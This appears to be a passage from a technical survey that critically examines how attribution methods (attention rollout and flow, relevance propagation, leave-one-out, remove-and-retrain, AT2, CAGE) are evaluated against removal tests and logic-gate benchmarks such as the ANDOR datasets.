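Shi and colleagues say they divided the clauses equally into those that the model considered likely to belong to the core and those it considered unlikely. They then added up the attention weights:

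| Clauses linked by attention | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Likely and likely | 68.27% |
| Likely and unlikely | 14.95% |
| Unlikely and likely | 14.01% |
| Unlikely and unlikely | 2.77% |

They conclude that the model focuses mainly on the clauses that contribute most to unsatisfiability. But these figures don't fit an equal division of the clauses. Each clause's attention weights sum to 1, so if half the clauses are in the "likely" group, that group must give half of all the attention. In the table, it gives about 83 percent.

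If 83 percent of the clauses were in the "likely" group, even attention would produce shares of about 69, 14, 14 and 3 percent, very close to the reported ones. Unless Shi and colleagues counted the weights differently, their figures don't show that the model prefers core clauses.

The groups also come from the model's own predictions, not the true cores, and the model was trained with labels showing which clauses belong to a core. Even a real preference for core clauses would therefore be weak evidence that attention finds the relevant clauses without such labels. Shi and colleagues also trained a version without them, which lowered accuracy on formulas with 3 to 10 variables only from 94 to 89 percent. Comparing that version's attention with the true cores would be a better test.

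## Removing tokens to check the scores

If low flow correctly marks the tokens for $a$ in $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ as unimportant to the satisfiability model, then removing or replacing them should not change the model's answer.

### Removing one token or many

Leave-one-out removes a single token $i$ from the input $x$ and measures how much the model's output $f$ for the answer in question falls:

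$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f$ can be the probability or the logit of the answer. This takes one extra model run per token. Researchers then check whether an attribution method's scores correlate with these drops.

Other tests remove tokens cumulatively. Most-relevant-first removal starts with the highest-scoring token, and the output should fall quickly if the scores are faithful. Least-relevant-first removal starts with the lowest-scoring token, and the output should stay high for as long as possible. Least-relevant-first removal more directly tests a claim that low-scoring tokens are unimportant.

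One can remove a token by deleting it, replacing it with a symbol for an unknown word, or blocking all attention to its position. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the position but lets the token there take any value in the vocabulary, then measures how much less probable the model's response becomes.

### Why logic strains the test

Take two gates whose inputs are both true, and remove an input by setting it to 0:

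| Inputs kept | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For OR, leave-one-out gives both inputs a score of 0 because removing either one alone doesn't change the output, even though removing both reverses it. For AND, both inputs score 1.

Averaging over combinations avoids the zeros. In the OR gate, the output averages 1 when we keep the first input and 0.5 when we remove it, so the first input scores 0.5, and so does the second. But both inputs of the AND gate also score 0.5, so the scores don't show whether either input is enough or both are needed.

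The result also depends on the replacement value. If an AND gate receives (0, 1), its output is 0 because of the first input. Setting that input to 0 changes nothing, so the input would seem unimportant. We have to flip it to 1 to see its effect.

Deletion is even less suitable for formulas. Of the eight tokens in "b|(a&!a)", only the negation sign can be deleted without making the formula malformed. Every other deletion leaves an unmatched bracket or a missing operand or connective. If the model's answer then changes, the token may have mattered, or the model may handle malformed input badly.

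Replacing one variable with another keeps the formula well-formed, but it tests a different formula rather than the absence of a token. Averaging over the whole vocabulary would bring back malformed input, since most positions in a formula accept only a few symbols. For logic, it would be better to average only over symbols that keep the formula well-formed.

### Removing and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes remove and retrain (ROAR), which deals with unfamiliar inputs by training new models on them. The researcher ranks the inputs by score, removes the top-ranked share throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed inputs carried information that the remaining ones could not supply. The paper repeats the training five times for each method and each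 share removed. On artificial data, accuracy did not fall until 75 percent of the features had been removed, the point at which informative features began to be removed.

Removing inputs and retraining the model (ROAR) takes a lot of computation, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used it only on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images. Two methods with smooth heat maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's heat maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry heat maps.

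The larger problem for judging faithfulness is that ROAR evaluates new, retrained models. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than it reflects the model whose scores are being tested. Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. The 2018 paper notes that if several variables are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

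In logic problems, the choice of which input to remove can reveal that input's value. Suppose an OR dataset has two inputs and equal numbers of true and false outputs, so (0, 0) makes up half of the rows and the other three combinations make up one sixth each. One method chooses a true input over a false one, and chooses the first input when the two are equal. Another method always chooses the first input. If we hide the chosen input and retrain, the best possible accuracy is 5/6 for both methods, although only one of them uses the input values. With the value-sensitive method, the second input is hidden only in the row (0, 1), so a new model can learn that the output is true whenever the second input is hidden.

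### Critical sentences

A list of facts and rules stays well-formed if we remove a whole sentence. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained RoBERTa to judge statements against such lists, with about 99 percent accuracy. They then took 5,904 questions with provable statements and no negation, and removed each sentence in turn. The questions had about 19 sentences each, so this gave 113,978 shortened problems.

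They count a sentence as critical if it appears in every proof of the statement, as "Alice is happy" does in the problem with two proofs. This definition avoids the problem of redundancy because it leaves out sentences that the model could do without.

| Sentence removed | Number of removals | Correct response | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20,746 | Change to "false" | 81% |
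| Not critical | 93,232 | Stay with "true" | over 99% |

On average across questions, 98.7 percent of the sentences whose removal changed the answer were critical, and 86.9 percent of the critical sentences changed the answer when removed. The two sets were identical for over 70 percent of the questions.

This is good evidence that the model's answers usually depend on the premises that the proof needs. But in 3,895 cases the model still answered "true" after the removal of a premise made the statement unprovable. Its accuracy was 81.2 percent on problems with a critical sentence missing, compared with 99.4 percent on the originals. These problems still contain most of a proof, and the model may have seen few like them in training.

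The 3,895 exceptions would be a useful test for attention scores because the two standards conflict there. The removed sentence would score high if attention matches the proof and low if it matches the effect of removing the sentence.

In *PRover*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with a model that writes a proof alongside its answer. This model identified exactly the critical sentences in 78.1 percent of cases, compared with 74.5 percent for the earlier model. They argue that removing single sentences is a limited form of explanation, because it shows which sentences matter but not how they connect.

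They also object that the test fails with negation, because removing a fact can create a proof as well as destroy one. Clark and colleagues had excluded negation for that reason. In these datasets, a statement counts as false if it isn't provable. Given the rule "if not tired, then calm", removing the fact "Alice is tired" therefore makes "Alice is calm" provable.

### Do attention scores predict the effect of removal?

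Abnar and Zuidema's original evidence for rollout and flow came from a leave-one-out test they call blank-out. For 2,000 examples of the verb-number task, on which their model was 96 percent accurate, they replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word symbol and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores at each layer. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

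| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow did much better than raw attention, but raw attention from layer 1 did almost as well as either. On this measure, flow is clearly ahead of rollout only in the middle layers, and the two are practically equal at layer 6, although Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable. At layer 1, the methods differ only in the residual correction, which can change the rank of only one token, the classification token. Yet the correction coincides with a fall from 0.69 to 0.32, so the result is sensitive to how one treats that token.

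The verb-number task also suits leave-one-out, since a single noun usually determines the answer. A second experiment used a pre-trained model and 100 film-review sentences, and compared the attention-based scores with gradients instead of blank-out. The last-layer correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rollout on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They blocked attention to one token at a time and computed ordinary correlations, which depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. They also removed tokens cumulatively in both orders. In the table, "gap" is the difference between the two curves this produces, and a larger gap means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. SST texts are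 short, and IMDB texts are longer.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP, the earlier form of relevance propagation, treats attention weights as constants. You et al. conclude that passing relevance back through softmax, as AttnLRP does, is a major source of disagreement with leave-one-out. But AttnLRP has the larger gap on SST, so which method looks better depends on the test.

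The first row of the table shows that on IMDB, the gap for leave-one-out scores is less than half that for either form of relevance propagation. Leave-one-out scores are by definition exact for the removal of a single token, but they are evidently a poor guide to the effect of removing many tokens together. One likely reason is that long reviews state their verdict more than once, which makes the statements redundant in the same way as two true inputs to an OR gate.

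You et al. also prove that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies numbers. Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4, but the same happens with a three-input AND, which is the product $x_1x_2x_3$. Suppose all three inputs are 1 and each multiplication divides its relevance equally between its two factors. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, whereas $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The function is symmetric in its inputs, and leave-one-out gives each a score of 1.

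### Learning which heads to use

Instead of averaging over heads, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit a coefficient for each one. Their method, AT2, scores a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, by

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s).$$

$\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ come from removal experiments:

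1. Take an input and the response that the model gave to it.
2. Remove each source with probability 1/2 by blocking attention to it, and compute how probable the same response now is.
3. Repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples.
4. Choose the coefficients so that the sum of the remaining sources' scores correlates as closely as possible with the log odds of the response.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. The coefficients then apply to new inputs, and scoring each input takes less than half as long as one run of the model, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

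Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring the fall in the response's log probability, and by checking whether summed scores predicted the effects of random removals. On summarising and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. It performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to each example, which takes at least 32 runs per example. Averaged attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini at least partly because of the averaging, since the attention weights themselves contained useful information about the effects of removal.

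The method also worked for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, when the sources included parts of that reasoning. Coefficients fitted on law, logic and mathematics problems still worked on reading comprehension and questions about global opinion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to discard the less important passages supplied with questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and the model's answers improved.

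Randomly removing about half the sources suits logic better than leave-one-out does, because it often removes redundant inputs together. In the OR example, a linear fit to these removals would credit both inputs. But AT2 also adds up the scores of separate sources, so, like the averages above, it cannot distinguish premises that are alternatives from premises that are both needed. Because AT2 learns from removals, good performance on removal tests is not independent evidence that removal measures the right thing.

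### Learning from human highlights

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also learns how to combine attention weights, but from annotations of important words. Its method, ExpNet, is a small network that receives 24 numbers for each token, which are the attention weights to and from BERT's classification token in each of the last layer's 12 heads. ExpNet outputs the probability that an annotator would mark the token as important.

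Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it against human highlights on a third. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of marked tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the method marked.

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
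| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scored highest on all three tasks. On grammar, Mihaila reports a 31 percent improvement over the best established method. However, random marking also beat every established method on that task, and ExpNet's lead over random marking is 21 percent. The established methods had to mark 15 tokens per sentence, which may be nearly all the tokens in a short sentence.

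Mihaila defends the use of human highlights by arguing that removing words produces unnatural input and that a model can often compensate for the loss of an important word. Both objections are sound, and the OR gate illustrates the second. But agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, so it cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Such a network, if trained on proofs, might learn to highlight the right premises even for a BERT model that had answered by counting rules, as long as the BERT model's attention patterns distinguished those premises from the rest.

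### When the model writes out its reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, the steps it writes can make parts of the prompt redundant. Suppose the prompt says that Alice is happy, that happy people are calm and that calm people are kind. The model writes "Alice is calm" and then answers that she is kind. If we delete the rule that happy people are calm but keep the written step, the answer may stay just as probable, because the model can use the step instead. Leave-one-out on the final answer would then give the rule a score near zero, even though the model may have needed it to write the step.

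Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by passing influence back through the written text. Their framework, CAGE, starts from any method that scores the direct influence of earlier tokens on a later one. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1 and then adds up the influence along all paths from the prompt. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences, the total is

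$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

With illustrative numbers for the example about Alice, the calculation looks like this:

| Source | Influence on "Alice is calm" | Direct influence on the answer | Total influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice is happy" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| "If happy, then calm" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| "If calm, then kind" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
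| The written step | – | 0.5 | passed back to the prompt |

Earlier methods use only direct influence, so they would give the rule about happy people a score of zero. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent over methods that use only direct influence. CAGE's calculation resembles rollout, with written tokens in place of layers, and makes similar assumptions. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. Like the method of Chefer and colleagues, CAGE discards evidence against the answer.

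Another approach is to explain the whole response instead of just the answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds up the log probabilities of all the target tokens, which takes computation roughly proportional to their number. In the example about Alice, deleting the rule about happy people should then lower the probability of the written step. *DeltaTrace* (2026) also scores reasoning and answer together, and it keeps the signs, so a source can count for or against the response. On Qwen3.5-9B, it did better than an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another.

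*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how the steps of a written chain of reasoning influence one another. Its method, AttriCoT, needs no access to attention weights, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In removal-style tests on five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's scores were more faithful than those of the alternatives.

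## Exhaustive tests on logic gates

Eight true-or-false inputs have only 256 possible combinations, so researchers can compute attribution scores for every one and compare them with the logic. Schwenke and Atzmueller did this for a range of attribution methods in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, then with more datasets and methods in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*.

### The ANDOR datasets

In the first study, each row feeds one AND, one OR and one XOR gate. With AND as the top-level gate and two inputs per gate, the output is

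$$(a_1 \land a_2) \land (o_1 \lor o_2) \land (x_1 \oplus x_2)$$

The row also contains two baseline inputs, $b_1$ and $b_2$, that never affect the output. A good method should score every needed input above both of them.

Three settings, each with AND, OR or XOR on top, make nine datasets:

| Setting | Inputs per gate | Possible values | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2inBinary | 2 | −1, 1 | 256 |
| 2inQuaternary | 2 | −1, −0.333, 0.333, 1 | 65,536 |
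| 3inBinary | 3 | −1, 1 | 4,096 |

In the second setting, −0.333 and 1 count as true. Inputs alternate between false and true as their value rises, so a network can't use a simple threshold even for a single input. This may be partly why these datasets were the hardest for the methods.

Schwenke and Atzmueller trained two-layer Transformers and small convolutional networks, a type mostly used for images. They balanced the training data by repeating rows with the rarer answer. They trained 33,600 networks in total, including those they later retrained on masked data. Their main results come from the 233 original networks that answered every row of a held-out test set correctly.

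For the 256-row datasets, the test set contained about 26 rows, a tenth of the total. When the top gate is AND, only 24 of the 256 rows have the output "true", so the test set would typically contain two or three of them. A perfect test result is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that the network computes the whole function. However, Schwenke and Atzmueller also ran every experiment with all rows in both the training and the test set, and got similar results.

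They compared 12 attribution methods. Three work only on Transformers:

- **LRP-Rollout** is attention rollout, run in the relevance-propagation code of Chefer and colleagues.
- **LRP-Transformer CLS** is the method of Chefer and colleagues, with scores read from an extra classification token.
- **LRP-Transformer** is the same method without that token, so it produces a matrix that has to be reduced to one score per input.

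The second study added raw attention. For raw attention, LRP-Rollout and LRP-Transformer, it reduced each row of the matrix to a single score by taking the row's maximum. If each row holds the attention that one position pays to the others, as is usual, this score measures how sharply that position focuses its attention, rather than how much attention it gets from the output position. The results for rollout may therefore not apply to its usual version.

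### Scoring one row

Suppose a method gives these scores to one row of the dataset with AND on top, writing 0 for false:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $o_1$ | $o_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

All three gates are true, so the output is true. The only minimal sufficient set contains $a_1$, $a_2$, $o_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

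**Needed information below baseline** is the share of rows in which a needed input scores below the highest baseline input. This row counts as an error because $x_2$ scores 0.07, which is below the 0.11 for $b_2$. When several inputs are redundant, the measure's assumptions require only one of them to score highly, although the printed definition could be read more strictly.

**Logical accuracy** measures whether the inputs left after masking still determine the output. If we hide every input that scores 0.11 or less, $a_1$, $a_2$, $o_1$ and $x_1$ stay visible. The AND and OR gates are certainly true, but the XOR gate depends on the hidden $x_2$, so the output is undefined. A second version of the measure allows statistical guesses, for example that an AND gate with two hidden inputs is probably false.

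Schwenke and Atzmueller then train a new network on the masked rows, as in ROAR. If the network's accuracy is higher than the logical accuracy, it must be using information beyond what follows logically from the visible values.

**Double class assignment** tests for one such source. The masking threshold is a fraction of the row's average score, so that some baseline inputs can stay visible. At 0.8 times the average, the threshold is 0.10, which hides $o_2$, $x_2$ and $b_1$ but not $b_2$. A second row differs only in $x_2$, which is 1, and both its XOR gate and its output are false. If the method hides $o_2$, $x_2$ and $b_2$ in that row, the six gate inputs look the same in both rows. A retrained network that still outputs "true" for the first and "false" for the second must be using the baseline inputs, for instance by detecting which of them is hidden.

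This is the full version of the measure. A minimal version makes the same comparison for the inputs of a single gate in rows where that gate must determine the output. The minimal version detects information that has moved to the masks of other gates.

### Needed inputs below irrelevant ones

Every method sometimes ranked a needed input below a baseline input. In the first study, average scores for baseline inputs were also often high, and scores for the same gate varied widely between rows. By contrast, random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on the same data gave the baseline inputs little importance.

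Errors were more common for the rarer output when the top-level gate was AND or OR, despite the balanced training data. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that networks may learn one answer and give the other by default. But the measure itself produces such a difference. In the example above, five needed inputs have to outrank two baseline inputs. Random scores would achieve this only one time in 21, compared with one time in three when the only needed input is a false input to the AND gate.

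Across all 256 rows with AND on top, random scores would fail on about 95 percent of the rows that output "true" and 65 percent of those that output "false". Comparing results for the two outputs is therefore weak evidence about a method's bias unless the comparison accounts for this difference in difficulty.

### Information in the masks

With ideal scores, one could hide most of each row without losing the answer. For the two settings with eight inputs, Schwenke and Atzmueller give this share as at least 80 percent when the top gate is AND or OR and at least 40 percent when it is XOR. Counting the smallest sufficient sets under their definition of XOR gives 81 and 53 percent, so their XOR figure is conservative.

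None of the methods came close to this ideal. Masking often left the output undefined, yet the retrained networks were considerably more accurate than the visible values should have allowed. For AND and OR on top, statistical guessing could explain almost all of the difference in the first study, but for XOR a large gap remained unexplained.

The double class assignments show that some of the missing information had moved to the baseline inputs. This was rare in the simpler datasets for five methods, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. With XOR on top, it happened consistently for every method, especially with four possible values per input. It happened more often at higher thresholds.

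As in the OR example for ROAR, the choice of which inputs to hide can reveal their values. Some methods, including Chefer and colleagues' method, start from the predicted answer, so their scores could carry that answer into the mask. That can't be the only cause of leakage, since integrated gradients and KernelSHAP also explain a chosen answer and leaked relatively little.

*Saliency Methods are Encoders* takes its title from this finding and leaves the cause open. The word "encode" may suggest more purpose than the evidence supports. A new network can extract the class from the pattern of scores, but the original network may not have used that pattern.

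### How the attention-based methods did

The second study expanded the comparison to 21 datasets, 14 methods and 404,880 networks. Besides the original nine datasets, it used single gates with four inputs and pairs of identical gates under a top-level gate. It also added a measure of how many relevant inputs, including redundant ones, fall below the baseline.

The table shows averages for networks with perfect test accuracy, in percent, or in percentage points for the accuracy gaps. The first two columns weight both outputs equally. The last column gives each method's average rank among the 14 methods on information capturing, the group of measures that compare scores with the baseline. Lower is better in every column.

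| Method | Rows with a needed input below baseline | Relevant inputs below baseline | Gap between retrained and logical accuracy | Gap after statistical guessing | Full double class assignments | Rank on information capturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 48.1 | 42.6 | 28.8 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| LRP-Rollout | 34.8 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 12.6 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| LRP-Transformer | 35.9 | 29.5 | 36.6 | 14.4 | 23.7 | 7.0 |
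| LRP-Transformer CLS | 53.0 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 26.4 | 21.5 | 22.3 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 9.5 |

Integrated gradients matched the gates' logic most closely. LRP-Rollout was better than raw attention at ranking needed inputs above irrelevant ones, but it leaked more information to the baseline inputs. The leak was larger on the minimal version of the measure, at 36 percent for LRP-Rollout and 21 percent for raw attention. Chefer's method with a classification token had the highest error rate of the 14 methods on needed inputs, at 53 percent.

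The comparison between attention-based methods and the others is not quite fair, because the attention-based methods ran only on Transformers, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP also ran on convolutional networks. The figures appear to average over both. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller also chose the treatment of negative scores that gave the fewest errors on needed inputs. Only methods that produce negative scores could benefit from this choice. One of these was integrated gradients, for which ignoring the sign worked best.

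When all the measures are combined, LRP-Rollout and integrated gradients tie for first place and raw attention comes third. Raw attention ranks this high, even though it missed a needed input in almost half the rows, because it did well on the masking measures and on a test of whether scores can serve as weights in a classifier. The first two columns are a better guide than the combined ranking to whether a heat map highlights the logically relevant inputs.

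Raw attention had one clear strength. A method's scores for gate inputs should be independent of its scores for baseline inputs, and raw attention had the lowest correlation between the two in nearly all the scenarios. Methods that propagate scores backwards through the network mostly had high correlations.

### Rankings by type of gate

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* also ranks the methods by the gates a dataset contains, including the top-level gate. The numbers below are average ranks across all groups of measures, from 1 (best) to 14 (worst).

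| Gates | Raw attention | LRP-Rollout | LRP-Transformer | LRP-Transformer CLS | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 6.6 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 10.9 | Integrated gradients (4.5) |
| OR only | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 7.1 | LRP-Rollout (3.8) |
| XOR only | 7.2 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.4 | Feature permutation (3.5) |
| AND and OR | 7.8 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 7.4 | Integrated gradients (2.4) |
| AND and XOR | 3.8 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 8.0 | Raw attention (3.8) |
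| OR and XOR | 5.1 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 10.5 | Raw attention (5.1) |
| All three | 3.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 11.1 | Raw attention (3.4) |

Feature permutation shuffles an input's values between rows and measures the effect on the output.

Schwenke and Atzmueller infer from the last rows that raw attention may do well on complex real data. This goes beyond the evidence, because a method's rank shows only how many others are worse, and all the methods had trouble with XOR. Each of the first six rows also rests on just two datasets, in which the gates have four inputs and therefore 16 combinations of relevant values. The last row rests on nine datasets and is the only one that includes inputs with four possible values or gates with three inputs.

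They also argue that recognising images and understanding text mostly involve AND and OR, since a class is a combination of parts, each of which can take many forms. On that view, the poor results for XOR matter less in practice. They still matter for logic problems, because "exactly one of these holds" is an ordinary constraint in a formula, and negation can make the effect of one variable depend on another in the same way.

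### Scores for pairs of inputs

A single score per input can't express how inputs work together. For two inputs, a simple measure of their interaction is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between two inputs is the effect of changing both from 0 to 1, minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. Its sign therefore distinguishes AND from OR, which averaged removal scores can't do.

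The second study includes SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley-based interactions of this kind, and treats the matrices from raw attention, LRP-Rollout and LRP-Transformer as pairwise scores. Unlike a Shapley-based interaction, an attention weight can't be negative, so it can't mark two inputs as redundant. For methods that give one score per input, the study repeats the scores to fill a matrix.

### The Global Coherence Representation

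To test what scores mean across a whole dataset, Schwenke and Atzmueller turn them into a simple classifier, the Global Coherence Representation. It works as follows:

1. For each class, position and possible value, average the scores that the value received at that position.
2. For a new row, add up the table entries for its values, once for each class.
3. Divide each sum by the highest sum possible for that class, and choose the class with the larger result.

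This version is called GTM. Another, FCAM, has an entry for every pair of values at every pair of positions. Both ignore an input by leaving its entry out of the sum, which neural networks can't do. Success is measured by fidelity, the share of rows where the table and the network give the same answer.

GTM adds up one contribution per input, so it can't represent XOR, for the same reason that a single attention head with a fixed query can't. FCAM can represent a two-input XOR because it has separate entries for the input pairs (0, 1) and (1, 1). Pairs may not be enough for XOR with more than two inputs.

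| Method | Fidelity of GTM | Fidelity of FCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| LRP-Rollout | 68.4% | 70.5% |
| LRP-Transformer | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | 57.9% | 60.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 50.1% | 63.4% |
| KernelSHAP | 51.1% | 67.0% |
| SHAP-IQ | 52.9% | 60.5% |

Raw attention gives the best FCAM of all 14 methods. Schwenke and Atzmueller take this as a sign that attention contains relevant information that needs further processing, and they also see an advantage in pairwise scores. However, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients improve by 16 and 13 points even though their matrices only repeat single scores. The extra information must come from the table, which now records which values occur together in each class.

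The table can classify rows even without useful scores. For example, suppose every input in every row of a four-input AND has a score of 1. The only row with the output "true" contains no zeros, so the entries for 0 in that class are empty. If empty entries count as 0, each of the 15 false rows gets a lower result for "true" than for "false", so the table classifies them all correctly. The true row is a tie. A useful control would be to run the same procedure with constant or random scores.

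Across the 21 datasets, always giving the more common answer would be right for about 77 percent of all possible rows on average, slightly above the fidelity of the best FCAM. Unless the fidelity scores weight both classes equally, the FCAMs do no better than this trivial rule.

Leaving out scores at or below the baseline lowered fidelity for some methods, which suggests that their low scores helped separate the classes. For other methods, it made no difference or raised fidelity.

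### The logic or the network

The error rates on needed inputs measure the scores' agreement with the gate's logic but not their faithfulness to the network. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that networks output real numbers, so a baseline input can shift the output slightly without changing the answer. A score that reflects this shift is wrong by the gate's logic but may be faithful to the network.

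Retraining doesn't show whether the scores are faithful to the original network, because it tests a new one. A direct test would be to flip $b_2$ in all 256 rows, run the original network again and compare the change in its output with the score for $b_2$. With so few rows, this would take little compute. If the output barely changed while $b_2$ scored higher than needed inputs, the score would be both illogical and unfaithful.

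The networks are also tiny compared with current language models. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that a method which fails on simple gates can't be trusted on harder tasks that contain the same relations. This is a reasonable warning that the method isn't guaranteed to work on those tasks, but it can't be used to predict error rates in larger models, which may represent the same gate quite differently.

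### Other synthetic tests

Tritscher and colleagues had tested attribution on Boolean functions in 2020, also with neural networks trained to perfect accuracy. According to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, each dataset contains all 4,096 combinations of values for 12 binary features and lists the relevant features for each row. Most attribution methods explained functions without XOR perfectly but did worse on functions with XOR.

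Both later groups of researchers object to how this test treats redundancy. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no notion of relevance with a degree of responsibility. An input's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing that input can reverse the output. When both inputs are true, each has a responsibility of 1 in a two-input AND and 1/2 in a two-input OR. This separates necessary inputs from redundant ones, but the final comparison uses a distance between probability distributions, and scaling the values to sum to 1 gives (0.5, 0.5) for both gates.

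They generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and trained feed-forward networks on them. The table gives the average distance from the correct responsibilities for formulas with 10 variables, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | AND and OR only | With NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradients | 0.146 | 0.122 |
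| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

Most methods did worse with NOT and XOR, though plain gradients did slightly better. B-ReX is Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' own method. It estimates responsibility, which the test also uses as its answer key, so part of B-ReX's lead comes from the test's design.

In a repeat of the experiment by Tritscher and colleagues, KernelSHAP identified exactly the relevant inputs of an AND in only 7 percent of rows, while another method of estimating Shapley values did so in 88 percent. Since both methods approximate the same quantity, the difference probably comes from the software or its default settings. The ANDOR studies used KernelSHAP from the same software library, so its poor results there may not be evidence against Shapley values themselves.

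*XAI-Units* (2025), a software package for testing attribution methods, supplies correct scores for single AND and OR gates but not for Boolean formulas in general. The stated reason is that a reference input is hard to define for such formulas. Choosing a value to represent a missing token poses the same difficulty.

In all the Boolean datasets, each input keeps its position, so a network can learn that positions 7 and 8 never matter. In a formula, a token's role depends on the brackets, connectives and variable names around it. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (Yalcin, Fan and Liu, 2021) avoids fixed positions by using strings generated from formal grammars, which are sets of rules that build strings step by step. A string is labelled positive if some rule has produced enough of its symbols. Those symbols are the correct explanation, and they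 can appear anywhere in the string.

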